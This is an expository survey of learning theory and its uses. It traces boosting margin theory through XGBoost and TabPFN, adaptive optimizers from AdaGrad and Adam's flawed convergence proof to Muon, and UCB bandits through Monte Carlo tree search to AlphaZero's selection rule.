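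Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, ran AdaBoost on a standard set of letter images, with the decision-tree program C4.5 as the weak learner. A decision tree sorts a case by a sequence of questions about its features. A single tree had a test error of 13.8 percent. After five rounds of boosting, the training error was zero and the test error was 8.4 percent. After 1,000 rounds, the combined trees had more than two million nodes, and the test error had fallen to 3.1 percent.

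They explained that training error measures only whether the vote is right, not how decisive it is. They defined the margin of an example as the share of the voting weight for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong label. After five rounds, about 7.7 percent of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did.

They also proved that wide margins help on new cases. With two classes, the bound has the form

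error on new cases ≤ share of training examples with margin at most θ + a term of order √(d/(mθ²)),

leaving out logarithms, where m is the number of examples. The number of rounds does not appear. To see why, draw 50 of the rules at random, with probabilities equal to their voting weights, and give each one vote. On an example with a margin of 0.5, this small committee gives the wrong label less than 0.2 percent of the time. A vote with wide margins therefore behaves almost like a much smaller one, and there are few enough small ones for a counting argument to work.

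Schapire and colleagues proved that AdaBoost also increases the margins. When each rule has 40 percent error, their formula guarantees that all 1,000 examples have margins above 0.05 by round 673, long after the training error must have reached zero. This explains why later rounds can still help, but the explanation is only qualitative, since they described their bounds as too loose for practical predictions. The idea resembles Vapnik's argument for support vector machines, although support vector machines measure the margin as a distance in space.

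### Breiman's objection and a reply

The statistician Leo Breiman tested the margin explanation in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999). He designed arc-gv, a variant of AdaBoost that maximizes the smallest margin of any training example. If wide margins fully explained performance on new cases, arc-gv should have done better than AdaBoost. It had wider margins but did worse, and Breiman concluded that the explanation was incomplete.

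Seven years later, Reyzin and Schapire repeated the test in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006). Like Breiman, they used decision trees with exactly 16 leaves (end points), so that both algorithms would combine trees of the same size. They ran each algorithm for 500 rounds and averaged the results of ten trials.

| Data set | Test error: AdaBoost / arc-gv | Smallest margin: AdaBoost / arc-gv | Tree depth: AdaBoost / arc-gv |
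|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% / 3.04% | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 3.46% / 7.69% | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% / 1.76% | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% / 2.38% | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18% / 3.45% | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Breiman's result held up, but arc-gv had also built deeper trees. A deeper tree tests more conditions before making some of its predictions, so it is more likely to fit chance patterns in the sample. The margin bound depends on the complexity of the weak rules as well as on the margins, so a worse result from more complex trees does not contradict the bound.

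The evidence for this reply is stronger on some datasets than on others. For the digits 1 and 7, the depths are almost equal, yet arc-gv's error is nearly twice as high. The ionosphere tests used only 36 examples, so the large gap there is the difference between about one mistake and about three.

Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, trees with a single question, so that neither algorithm could gain margin by building more complex rules. AdaBoost had a much higher average margin than arc-gv on all five data sets (0.27 against 0.07 for breast cancer) and a slightly lower test error on four. This fits a bound that depends on all the margins, not only the smallest. They could not find any class of rules of constant complexity for which arc-gv had higher margins overall, so they could not run the most direct test of the theory.

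Zhou notes in *Boosting 25 Years* that Breiman had proved a tighter bound than the 1998 one using only the smallest margin. Defenders of the theory therefore needed a still tighter bound that used the whole distribution of margins. Zhou and Wei Gao published one in 2013, and it suggests that both the average and the variance of the margins matter.

### Boosting as stagewise fitting

In 2000 the statisticians Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani showed that one can derive AdaBoost without PAC theory. In their derivation, each label y is +1 or −1, and the prediction is the sign of f(x), a weighted sum of rules. Each example has the exponential loss e^(−y f(x)), which is small when f(x) is far from zero with the correct sign and large when it is far from zero with the wrong sign. The algorithm builds f one rule at a time, choosing each new rule and its coefficient to reduce the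 total loss without changing the earlier ones.

Adding α × h(x) to f multiplies the loss of an example by e^(−α) if h is right and by e^α if it is wrong. The current losses thus act as weights on the examples. If ε is the weighted error of h, the total loss changes by the factor

(1 − ε)e^(−α) + εe^α,

which is smallest at α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε). This is half of AdaBoost's voting weight, and halving every vote changes no outcome. The factor is then 2√(ε(1 − ε)), as in the training-error bound.

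The exponential loss in this derivation could be replaced with another. Friedman's gradient boosting, published in 2001, works with any differentiable loss. In each round it calculates the negative gradient of the loss with respect to each example's prediction, which gives the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and fits a small tree to these values. For squared error, the values are the remaining errors.

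Suppose three houses sold for $200,000, $300,000 and $500,000. The first prediction is the average, about $333,000, which leaves errors of −133, −33 and +167 (in thousands). A tree with one question might separate the most expensive house from the others and output −83 for the two cheaper houses and +167 for the expensive one. The program adds a fraction of this output, perhaps a tenth, to its predictions and fits the next tree to the remaining errors.

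Zhou's main complaint about the statistical derivation is that it does not explain why AdaBoost so often resists overfitting. He also cites experiments by David Mease and Abraham Wyner (2008) in which some of the derivation's practical advice, such as using very small trees, turned out to be wrong. Boosting can still overfit. Abe and Lozano report that running it forever can leave its error above the lowest possible level even with unlimited data, and that Peter Bartlett and Mikhail Traskin proved that stopping early enough avoids this for AdaBoost.

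### XGBoost

In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones used AdaBoost to select simple image features for a face detector that was about as accurate as the best earlier ones and 15 times faster. The form of boosting that spread most widely on tabular data was gradient boosting with trees, particularly in XGBoost, a program by Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin.

XGBoost uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and adds a penalty for large outputs. If G is the sum of the slopes for the examples in a leaf and H is the sum of the curvatures, the leaf's output is −G/(H + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, chosen by the engineer. In the house example, with λ = 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the output shrinks from −83 to −56 for the two cheaper houses and from 167 to 83 for the single expensive one. The penalty has more effect on leaves with few examples.

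Most of the other additions concern computing. An exact algorithm tries every question about every feature, which takes too long on large tables. To save time, XGBoost can try only questions at approximate percentiles of each feature. According to *DP-XGBoost* (2021), which adapts the program to protect personal data, about 50 candidates per feature give a very good balance of accuracy and speed. At each question, XGBoost tries sending cases with missing values left and then right, and keeps the better choice. It also arranges data to suit the processor's fast memory and can work on tables too large for main memory. *XGBoost* (2016) reports that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published in 2015 on the blog of the machine learning competition site Kaggle used the program.

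Little of the PAC theory applies to XGBoost as people use it. A weak rule is defined as one that classifies slightly better than random guessing, so the definition does not cover tasks such as predicting a price. AdaBoost's training-error bound does not cover other losses or the practice of adding only a fraction of each tree. Engineers usually choose the number of trees by watching the error on examples held back from training. Chen and Guestrin's theorem about their method of finding percentiles bounds the error in the percentiles, not in the predictions. Weak learnability did inspire XGBoost's basic plan, which is to train many poor rules in sequence, each on the failures of the ones before it, and add them up.

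### Label noise

In 2008 Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that random errors in the training labels can make boosters fail if they minimize a convex loss in stages, as AdaBoost does. For any such booster and any noise rate between zero and one half, they constructed data that the booster learns perfectly from correct labels but classifies no better than a coin flip when that fraction of the training labels is wrong at random.

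A small version of their example has four equally common cases, all truly positive, with two features each. One case is (1, 0), two are (0.05, −0.05) and one is (0.05, 0.25). The weak rules are the two features, and the first classifies every case correctly because it is always positive. If 10 percent of the labels are flipped, the exponential loss is smallest when the first feature has a weight of about 1.3 and the second about 2.0. The two cases at (0.05, −0.05) then have negative scores, so half of the predictions are wrong. A larger weight on the first feature would correct them, but it would greatly increase the loss on the flipped labels at (1, 0).

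This worst case depends on the weak rules as much as on the loss. A tree with three leaves could put each of the three kinds of example in its own leaf and label each leaf by majority vote. Engineers still have reason to be careful with exponential loss when they suspect label errors.

### Boosted trees and TabPFN

Boosted trees generally outperformed neural networks on tabular data throughout the 2010s. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues described the second version of TabPFN, a strong rival, in *Nature*. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Given the labeled rows of a new table, it predicts the missing labels with no further training. They reported that on tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest other methods did after four hours of tuning.

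In June 2025 the benchmark TabArena compared many methods on 51 data sets. Boosted trees remained strong contenders, while pretrained networks did best on the smaller tables. In November 2025 Prior Labs released TabPFN-2.5 and reported that, with default settings, it beat default XGBoost on every classification table with at most 10,000 rows and 500 features. On larger tables, with up to 100,000 rows, it won 87 percent of the time. These are the developer's own figures, and XGBoost usually improves with tuning, although Prior Labs also reported a lead over tuned trees. None of these comparisons included tables with millions of rows, which XGBoost can handle.

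## Adaptive optimizers, from regret bounds to the training of large networks

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its error on the training examples is small. An optimizer is the procedure that sets how far to move each weight. Engineers have trained most large networks of the past decade with an optimizer called Adam or a close variant. Adam builds on AdaGrad, whose inventors found its central formula by minimizing a regret bound. The paper that introduced Adam included a regret theorem, but its proof was wrong.

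### Online gradient descent

In 2003 Martin Zinkevich introduced online convex optimization and proved a regret bound for a simple way of playing this repeated game. When the game is training a network, the player's point is the list of weights, and each round's loss is the network's error on a small batch of examples. The gradient g_t gives the slope of the loss in each weight at the current point x_t. Online gradient descent moves against the slope:

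x_{t+1} = x_t − η g_t.

The number η is the learning rate, or step size. If a step leaves the permitted set, the player moves to the nearest point inside it.

The proof follows the distance from the player to x*, the best fixed point in hindsight. Expanding the square of this distance after one step gives

|x_{t+1} − x*|² ≤ |x_t − x*|² − 2η g_t·(x_t − x*) + η²|g_t|².

Because the loss is convex, the player's regret in round t is at most g_t·(x_t − x*). A round with high regret therefore brings the player closer to x*, except for the last term, which is small when η is small. The distance starts no larger than D, the diameter of the permitted set, and cannot fall below zero, so there is a limit to how often this can happen. Adding up all T rounds gives

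regret ≤ D²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ|g_t|².

If no gradient is longer than G, then η = D/(G√T) makes the bound DG√T. It holds for any sequence of convex losses.

Small steps make the first term large, and large steps make the second term large. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (Streeter and McMahan, 2010) gives an example of each problem on the interval from 0 to D. If the loss is always −Gx, the best point is D, and a player with tiny steps takes many rounds to get there. If the loss is always G|x − ε| with ε close to zero, a player with large steps keeps jumping back and forth over the best point, ε.

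### A separate step size for each weight

Using one step size for all weights works poorly when some weights matter in nearly every round and others rarely do. Streeter and McMahan, who worked at Google, describe a program that predicts whether people will click on an ad next to their search results. Suppose it has one weight for each search query. The weight for a rare query needs large steps because it is rarely updated, but steps that large would make the weight for a popular query fluctuate too much.

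They treated each weight as a separate problem. If weight i may take any value in an interval of width D_i, the regret bound splits into a sum with one term for each weight:

D_i²/(2η_i) + (η_i/2) Σ g_{t,i}².

Setting the derivative in η_i to zero gives the best step size, η_i = D_i/√(Σ g_{t,i}²). This cannot be used directly, because the sum includes gradients from future rounds. Streeter and McMahan used the sum so far instead:

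η_{t,i} = D_i / √(2 × (g_{1,i}² + … + g_{t,i}²)).

They proved that the resulting bound is √2 times the bound for the best fixed step sizes, which a player could choose only in hindsight.

Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, independently reached the same rule and called it AdaGrad. They point out that the square root in the rule came from the formal analysis. AROW, a similar algorithm of the time, adapted its steps without a square root.

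Suppose a weight's gradient is 1 when its feature appears and 0 otherwise, and D_i is 1. After 10,000 appearances, AdaGrad's step is 1/√20,000, or about 0.007. After four appearances, it is 1/√8, or about 0.35, which is 50 times larger. These larger steps for rare features are useful because rare features can be very informative. For example, an unusual word may indicate a document's subject better than a common one.

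Giving each weight its own step size can make the regret bound much lower. In an example from McMahan and Streeter's *Adaptive Bound Optimization for Online Convex Optimization* (2010), the i-th most common feature appears with probability i^(−α), much as words do in text. With a million features and α = 1.5, the bound for separate step sizes is about 13 times lower than for a single one. McMahan and Streeter also constructed problems on which the regret itself differs. Any single non-increasing sequence of step sizes has regret of order T^(2/3) on these problems, while separate ones have regret of order √T. But if the weights must lie within a ball instead of a box, one common step size already gives the best bound of this kind.

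Google used the idea in its advertising system, as McMahan, Holt and colleagues reported in *Ad Click Prediction* in 2013. The system used a separate step size for each weight and an algorithm called FTRL-Proximal, where FTRL stands for "follow the regularized leader". In each round, the algorithm replaces every past loss with a linear approximation, then picks the weights that minimize the sum of these approximations plus a penalty for distance from its earlier choices. With no other penalties or limits on the weights, this gives the same updates as gradient descent with separate step sizes. This form makes it easy to add a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, so the program doesn't need to store them.

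The loss in this kind of click prediction is convex, and a regret bound holds even if users' behavior changes from month to month. The theorem therefore comes close to a guarantee for the core algorithm, provided the weights stay within a bounded set. However, it bounds the algorithm's loss only relative to that of the best fixed weights, and it does not cover the shortcuts that Google's engineers added to save memory.

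### RMSProp and Adam

AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients never decreases, so its step sizes never increase. This suits convex problems with rare features, but neural networks have non-convex losses, and most of their weights have a nonzero gradient in every round. The step sizes can become tiny long before training is finished.

In 2012 Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton presented a fix called RMSProp in an online course. They replaced the sum with a moving average, in which old gradients fade:

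v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t².

RMSProp, which was introduced in a lecture rather than derived from a theorem, moves each weight by η g_t/√v_t, where v_t is a running average of squared gradients. With a decay rate of β₂ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 rounds.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added a moving average of the gradients themselves, known as momentum:

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t.

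Adam moves each weight by η m_t/√v_t after correcting the running averages m_t and v_t for having started at zero. With the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the first gradient g gives m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g². Without the correction, the first step would be 3.2 times the learning rate. The correction divides m by 0.1 and v by 0.001, which makes the step exactly one learning rate. Multiplying every gradient by 100 would not change the steps, which is one reason the same settings work on many different networks.

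Kingma and Ba also offered a proof that Adam's regret bound is comparable to the best known for online convex optimization. The proof could justify using Adam on neural networks only informally, because it assumed convex losses, a shrinking learning rate and momentum that decays during training. Neural network losses are not convex, and engineers commonly keep the momentum setting constant.

### The error in Adam's proof

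The proof for gradient descent changes slightly when the step size varies. The distances to x* then contribute

½ Σ (1/η_t − 1/η_{t−1}) |x_t − x*|²,

with the 1/η_{t−1} term left out in the first round. If steps never grow, every bracket is positive or zero. One can then replace each distance with D, and the sum collapses to D²/(2η_T). AdaGrad's steps never grow, so its proof works.

Adam's steps can grow because v_t falls as a large gradient fades from the moving average, and Adam divides by the square root of v_t. When a step grows, the bracket is negative, and replacing the distance with D no longer gives an upper bound. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) showed that Kingma and Ba's proof wrongly assumed the brackets could not be negative. An earlier version won a best-paper award at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018.

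They also showed that the theorem itself was false. In their simplest counterexample the player chooses a number between −1 and 1, and the losses are Cx, −x and −x, repeating forever. With C = 3, the three losses add up to x, so the best point is −1. Reddi and colleagues set β₁ = 0, which means no momentum, and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²) = 0.1. Once the moving average settles into its cycle, Adam makes these moves:

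| Gradient | Moving average v | Move, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 |

Adam moves a total of +0.68 learning rates every three steps, so it drifts up to +1, the worst point in the interval, and stays near it. The three losses total 1 at +1 and −1 at −1, so the regret grows by about 2 every three rounds for as long as the game lasts. Ordinary gradient descent moves by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 learning rates every three steps and reaches −1, the best point.

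Adam goes wrong because it divides each gradient by an average that depends mostly on that same gradient. A gradient of 3 then moves the player only slightly further than a gradient of −1, and gradients of −1 occur twice as often.

With the usual decay of 0.999 instead of 0.1, and without momentum, v barely changes during the cycle, and Adam moves in the right direction by about 0.52 learning rates every three steps. But Reddi and colleagues proved that any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂ have a counterexample, in which the large gradient is larger and rarer than in the three-step cycle. They tried a gradient of 1,010 once every 101 rounds and −10 otherwise, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, and Adam again went to the wrong end.

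*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) gives counterexamples to Adam's convergence for all settings, using the gradient cycle 2 + δ, −1, −1 with a small positive δ. These do little harm at the usual settings. With β₂ = 0.999 and no momentum, δ must be below about 0.00075, so the average regret is less than 0.0005 per round. Large, rare gradients are a greater danger in practice.

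### Why engineers kept Adam

Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix called AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v_t so far, so that steps cannot grow. In the example with gradients 3, −1 and −1, AMSGrad divides all three by 2.87 and moves by −1.05 + 0.35 + 0.35 = −0.35 learning rates, in the right direction. For convex losses its regret is of order √T. The first proof of this also contained an error. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Phuong and Phong (2019) traced the error to treating momentum settings that vary from round to round as if they were equal, and they gave a corrected proof.

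Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam is still more widely used than AMSGrad. One explanation is that the counterexamples are problems constructed to make Adam fail at settings chosen in advance, while an engineer starts with a problem and can change the settings. Heilman and Mohanty cite results showing that, for a given problem, Adam converges with suitable decay settings.

AMSGrad's theorem does not cover neural networks either, so replacing Adam with AMSGrad does not provide a guarantee for training them. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple non-convex loss on which AMSGrad can settle at a local maximum, a point where every small move reduces the loss.

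AMSGrad's practical gains have also been inconsistent. Reddi and colleagues reported better results than Adam's on a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and on a small image classifier. In 2021 Robin Schmidt, Frank Schneider and Philipp Hennig compared fifteen optimizers, including AMSGrad, on a range of deep-learning problems, and none of the newer ones consistently beat Adam. AMSGrad also stores three numbers for each weight, while Adam stores two. For a model with 70 billion weights, the extra numbers take up 280 gigabytes at four bytes each.

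The counterexamples of Reddi and colleagues imply that β₂ should be close to 1, but engineers have moved away from this advice. BERT, a Google language model of 2018, used 0.999, but GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used 0.95, which averages over only about the last 20 steps. All four models used β₁ = 0.9, so the counterexamples apply to their settings. Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

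### Shampoo and Muon

AdaGrad also has a stronger version that accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. Duchi and colleagues proved a regret bound for it but called it impractical in high dimensions, because it needs a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its matrix would have a trillion entries.

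In 2018 Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer, one of AdaGrad's inventors, published a cheaper approximation called Shampoo. It uses the fact that a layer's weights form a table W with rows and columns, and so do their gradients G. Shampoo keeps one matrix L for the rows, which adds up G Gᵀ over time, and one matrix R for the columns, which adds up GᵀG. (Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns exchanged.) Its update is

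W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

For the layer in the example, L and R together have only two million entries. Gupta, Koren and Singer proved a regret bound of order √T for convex losses. Practical versions usually replace the sums with moving averages, as RMSProp did with AdaGrad's sums, and this removes the property the proof depends on.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues described in a 2024 blog post, is close to Shampoo without the long-run sums. Any matrix stretches space by certain factors along perpendicular directions. If L and R contain only the latest gradient G, Shampoo's formula keeps the directions of G and sets every stretching factor to 1. Muon does this to the momentum matrix, so a direction that is weak in the gradients gets as large a step as a dominant one. This resembles AdaGrad's treatment of rare features, although Muon equalizes directions in a matrix instead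 of single weights.

Calculating the factors exactly would be slow, so Muon uses Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. In its simplest form, each round replaces a factor s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over four rounds, a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999. Muon uses a modified formula that raises small factors faster but does not bring them as close to 1. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) describes a typical recipe that uses five rounds of this iteration, and AdamW for the parameters that Muon does not handle.

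Muon has no regret guarantee like AdaGrad's, and Heilman and Mohanty's counterexample also works against it. For a single weight, Muon without momentum uses only the sign of the gradient, so on the gradient sequence 3, −1, −1 it takes one step down and two equal steps up.

### What engineers use now

Published reports on open models show a partial move from AdamW to Muon. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, used AdamW, as did Hugging Face's small model SmolLM3 in July 2025. Apertus, from September 2025, used AdEMAMix, a variant of Adam that adds a second, much slower average of past gradients. Moonshot AI reported in February 2025 that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW for comparable results. In July it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a modified Muon. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 also used Muon.

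Smaller developers have followed. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a set of Portuguese language models, compared AdamW alone with a combination of AdamW and Muon on about 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The size of the gradient fluctuated less from step to step with the combination (0.077 against 0.191 on the paper's measure), and the developers adopted it. The comparison showed that training was steadier but did not show that the resulting model was better. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested Muon on larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion active at a time. It also tested SOAP, which runs Adam in a coordinate system taken from Shampoo's matrices.

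Developers' own comparisons of optimizers are hard to interpret, because more careful tuning alone can make one look better. The AlgoPerf benchmark tries to prevent this by fixing the networks, the data and the rules for tuning, then measuring how long each optimizer takes to reach a set result. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyzes its first competition, which involved about 4,000 training runs. Where entrants could tune their settings for each task within a fixed budget, a version of Shampoo won, and the organizers put its advantage over the baseline at about 28 percent. Where no tuning was allowed, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, and it was about 8 percent faster on average.

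Engineers normally lower the learning rate according to a schedule fixed before training. Schedule-Free AdamW replaces the schedule with a running average of the weights. Aaron Defazio and his co-authors based it on a theorem that turns any online algorithm with low regret into one whose averaged point converges when the losses are convex. The theorem requires a regret bound, which AdamW does not have in general.

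AlgoPerf has since added a language model. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that an updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first. The runner-up used an optimizer called Ademania with settings that made it effectively the same as AdamW.

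## Upper confidence bounds, tree search and AlphaZero

AdaGrad was designed for a setting where the learner sees the whole loss function after each round, but in a bandit problem the learner must also decide how often to try options that look worse. One answer from learning theory, the upper confidence bound, led to the search procedure in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which DeepMind used to master Go and chess. Engineers changed the formula so much along the way that its exploration term no longer comes from a confidence bound.

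### Optimism and UCB1

In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how much exploration is unavoidable. Suppose again that a news site has two headlines, with click rates of 5 and 4 percent, and does not know which is which. Any strategy that keeps regret low whichever headline is better must show the worse one to at least about (ln n)/D of the first n readers, once n is large. D is the KL divergence of the worse headline's rewards from the better one's, which is 0.00113 here. The site must therefore show the worse headline to at least about 10,200 of its first 100,000 readers and 12,300 of its first million.

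Lai and Robbins also found strategies that reach this limit in the long run. The learner calculates an index for each option, roughly the highest average reward that is still plausible given the results so far, and chooses the option with the highest index. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. An option can have a high index because it is good or because the learner has rarely tried it. Choosing it tends to earn a high reward if it is good, and otherwise the new results lower its index.

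Their index was hard to compute. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyzed a much simpler one. Their algorithm, UCB1, tries every option once and from then on chooses the option j with the highest value of

x̄_j + √(2 ln n / n_j),

where x̄_j is the option's average reward so far, n_j is the number of times the learner has chosen it, and n is the total number of choices. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

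Suppose option A has averaged 0.60 over 90 tries and option B has averaged 0.50 over 10. The bonuses are 0.32 for A and 0.96 for B, so the indices are 0.92 and 1.46, and UCB1 chooses B. If B keeps averaging 0.50, UCB1 tries it 44 times in a row before returning to A.

The proof uses the fact that UCB1 can choose a worse option in round t only if the best option's average is below its true value by more than its bonus, the worse option's average is above its true value by more than its bonus, or the worse option's bonus is more than half the gap Δ between the two true values. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from its expected value, gives each of the first two conditions a probability of at most 1/t⁴. The third becomes impossible once the worse option has been tried (8 ln n)/Δ² times. Over n rounds, UCB1 therefore chooses the worse option at most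 (8 ln n)/Δ² times on average, plus a constant of about 4.

This guarantee holds for any number of rounds and any rewards between 0 and 1, but it can be very loose. For the two headlines, Δ is 0.01, and the limit on how often the worse one is shown exceeds the total number of readers until there are about 1.1 million. Auer and colleagues also tried a variant, UCB1-TUNED, that gives a smaller bonus to options whose rewards vary little. It did substantially better in essentially all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

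### A bandit at every node

A program that plays a board game looks ahead through a tree. The root is the current position, each branch is a move, and each node is the position that results. Classical chess programs search the tree to some depth and score the positions there with an evaluation formula. Nobody had a good formula for Go. One alternative was to play many random games from a position and take the share of wins as its value. This is a Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling.

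Programs that did this chose the moves to sample uniformly or by rules of thumb. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated each node as a separate bandit problem in which the moves are the options. Their algorithm, UCT ("UCB applied to trees"), starts each simulation at the root and takes the move with the highest index at every node. When it reaches a position that the program has not stored, it evaluates that position, for instance with a random game, and adds the result to the average of every move on the path. At nodes where the opponent moves, it reverses the sign of the averages.

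If a program could ignore half of the moves at each of 20 levels of the search tree, its work would shrink by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

UCB1's proof does not carry over directly to tree search because it assumes that each option has a fixed average reward. In a tree, the average for a move drifts as the program learns to play better further down. Kocsis and Szepesvári widened the bonus to allow for this. They stated a theorem that, as the number of simulations n grows, the error in the estimated value at the root is of order (log n)/n and the chance of choosing the wrong move goes to zero. They left out most of the proofs for lack of space.

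They tested UCT on random game trees, some with two moves per position and a depth of 20, others with eight moves and a depth of eight. To settle on the right move, UCT needed about as many simulations as the number of positions that alpha-beta search, the classical method, had to examine. Plain Monte Carlo sampling kept a significant error rate. The tests used a bonus that shrinks with depth in the tree, unlike the bonus in the theorem, so the theorem did not cover the version of UCT that did well.

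### Crazy Stone and MoGo

Rémi Coulom reached a similar algorithm through engineering in the same year and named it Monte Carlo tree search. His program Crazy Stone, which played Go on a small 9 by 9 board, also grew its tree one simulation at a time. But it gave each move a share of the simulations according to how likely the move seemed to be better than the current favorite, using a formula Coulom designed by hand. As simulations accumulated, it also gradually shifted its value for a position from the average of all results towards the value of the best move. Crazy Stone had no regret bound, but it won a computer Go tournament.

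*Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* (Wang and Gelly, 2007) describes MoGo as the first Go program to use UCT. Wang and Gelly made MoGo much stronger by replacing purely random games with ones that follow local patterns of stones. MoGo also used UCB1-TUNED, the variant without a proof. By the time of the research report *Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go*, it was a top program on 9×9 and 13×13 boards.

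UCT has no results to guide it when it reaches a new position. *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (Gelly and Silver, 2007) addressed this with rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which credits a move with the result of every simulation in which the same player makes it, whether immediately or later. If MoGo spreads 1,000 simulations evenly over the 81 opening moves on a 9 by 9 board, each move comes first in only about 12. But a random game fills most of the board, so Black plays on a given point in nearly half of the simulations, and each move's RAVE average uses hundreds of results.

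The RAVE average is biased, because a good move on turn 30 may be a bad one now. The program therefore relies on it at first and shifts to the ordinary average as a move gets more simulations of its own. RAVE has no counterpart in bandit theory, where trying one option gives no information about the others. In *Achieving Master Level Play in 9 x 9 Computer Go*, Gelly and Silver (2008) also set the starting values of new positions with a function trained in advance on a million simple features.

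After adding RAVE, MoGo's programmers found that the program played best when they set the constant in front of the UCB bonus, the part of the formula that came from Hoeffding's inequality, to almost zero. RAVE averages change even for moves that the program has not tried, so neglected moves could become the top choice without a bonus.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that regret is the right measure for a search. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best algorithm for choosing moves during play. A news site loses a click whenever it shows the worse headline, but a bad move in a simulation just uses computing time, and only the final choice matters. An algorithm with low regret spends most of its trials on the option that looks best so far, although more trials of the runner-up might give more information about which is better.

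*Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) reported that tree search had greatly narrowed the gap between Go programs and the best human players, but that the programs were still far weaker.

### The selection rule of AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. It combined tree search with two neural networks. The policy network gave each legal move a probability, and the value network estimated who would win from a position.

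In 2011, Christopher Rosin had studied how a bandit algorithm can use such predictions. His algorithm PUCB (predictor + UCB) keeps a bonus like UCB1's and subtracts a penalty that is larger for options to which the predictor gives less weight. He proved that its regret is at most of order (1/M)√(n log n), where M is the weight the predictor gives to the best option. UCB1's worst-case regret with K options is of order √(K n log n). By this comparison, a prediction helps when M exceeds 1/√K, which is about 5 percent for the 361 points of a full-size Go board.

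DeepMind called its rule a variant of PUCT, the name for Rosin's idea applied to trees. At each node, AlphaGo, AlphaZero and their relatives choose the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that took move a from this position, and corresponds to the average reward in UCB1. AlphaZero gets these values from its network instead of from random games. P(a) is the probability the policy network gives move a. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(a) is the number that took move a, and c is a constant the engineers choose.

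AlphaGo's selection rule keeps only the Q(a) term from UCB1. UCB1's bonus shrinks like 1/√n, as does the uncertainty in an average of n results. AlphaGo's bonus shrinks like 1/n, and it grows with √N, much faster than UCB1's √(ln N). AlphaGo's rule also multiplies the bonus by P(a), whereas Rosin subtracted a separate penalty, so Rosin's theorem does not cover it. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, call the rule handcrafted and at most loosely inspired by bandits.

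The factor P(a) strongly affects which moves the program tries. Suppose values run from 0 (loss) to 1 (win), c is 2, and 400 simulations have passed through a position. The favorite move has a probability of 0.6, 300 visits and an average of 0.55, so it scores 0.55 + 0.08 = 0.63. A move with a probability of 0.05, nine visits and an average of 0.50 scores 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, so the next simulation takes it. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 scores only 0.04 if the program counts its unknown average as 0. If the other scores stay near 0.6, the program will first try this move after about 90,000 simulations, whereas AlphaZero used 800 per move in training. UCB1 would have tried it at the start. AlphaGo lost one game to Lee after he played a move that its network had given a probability of about one in 10,000, according to DeepMind.

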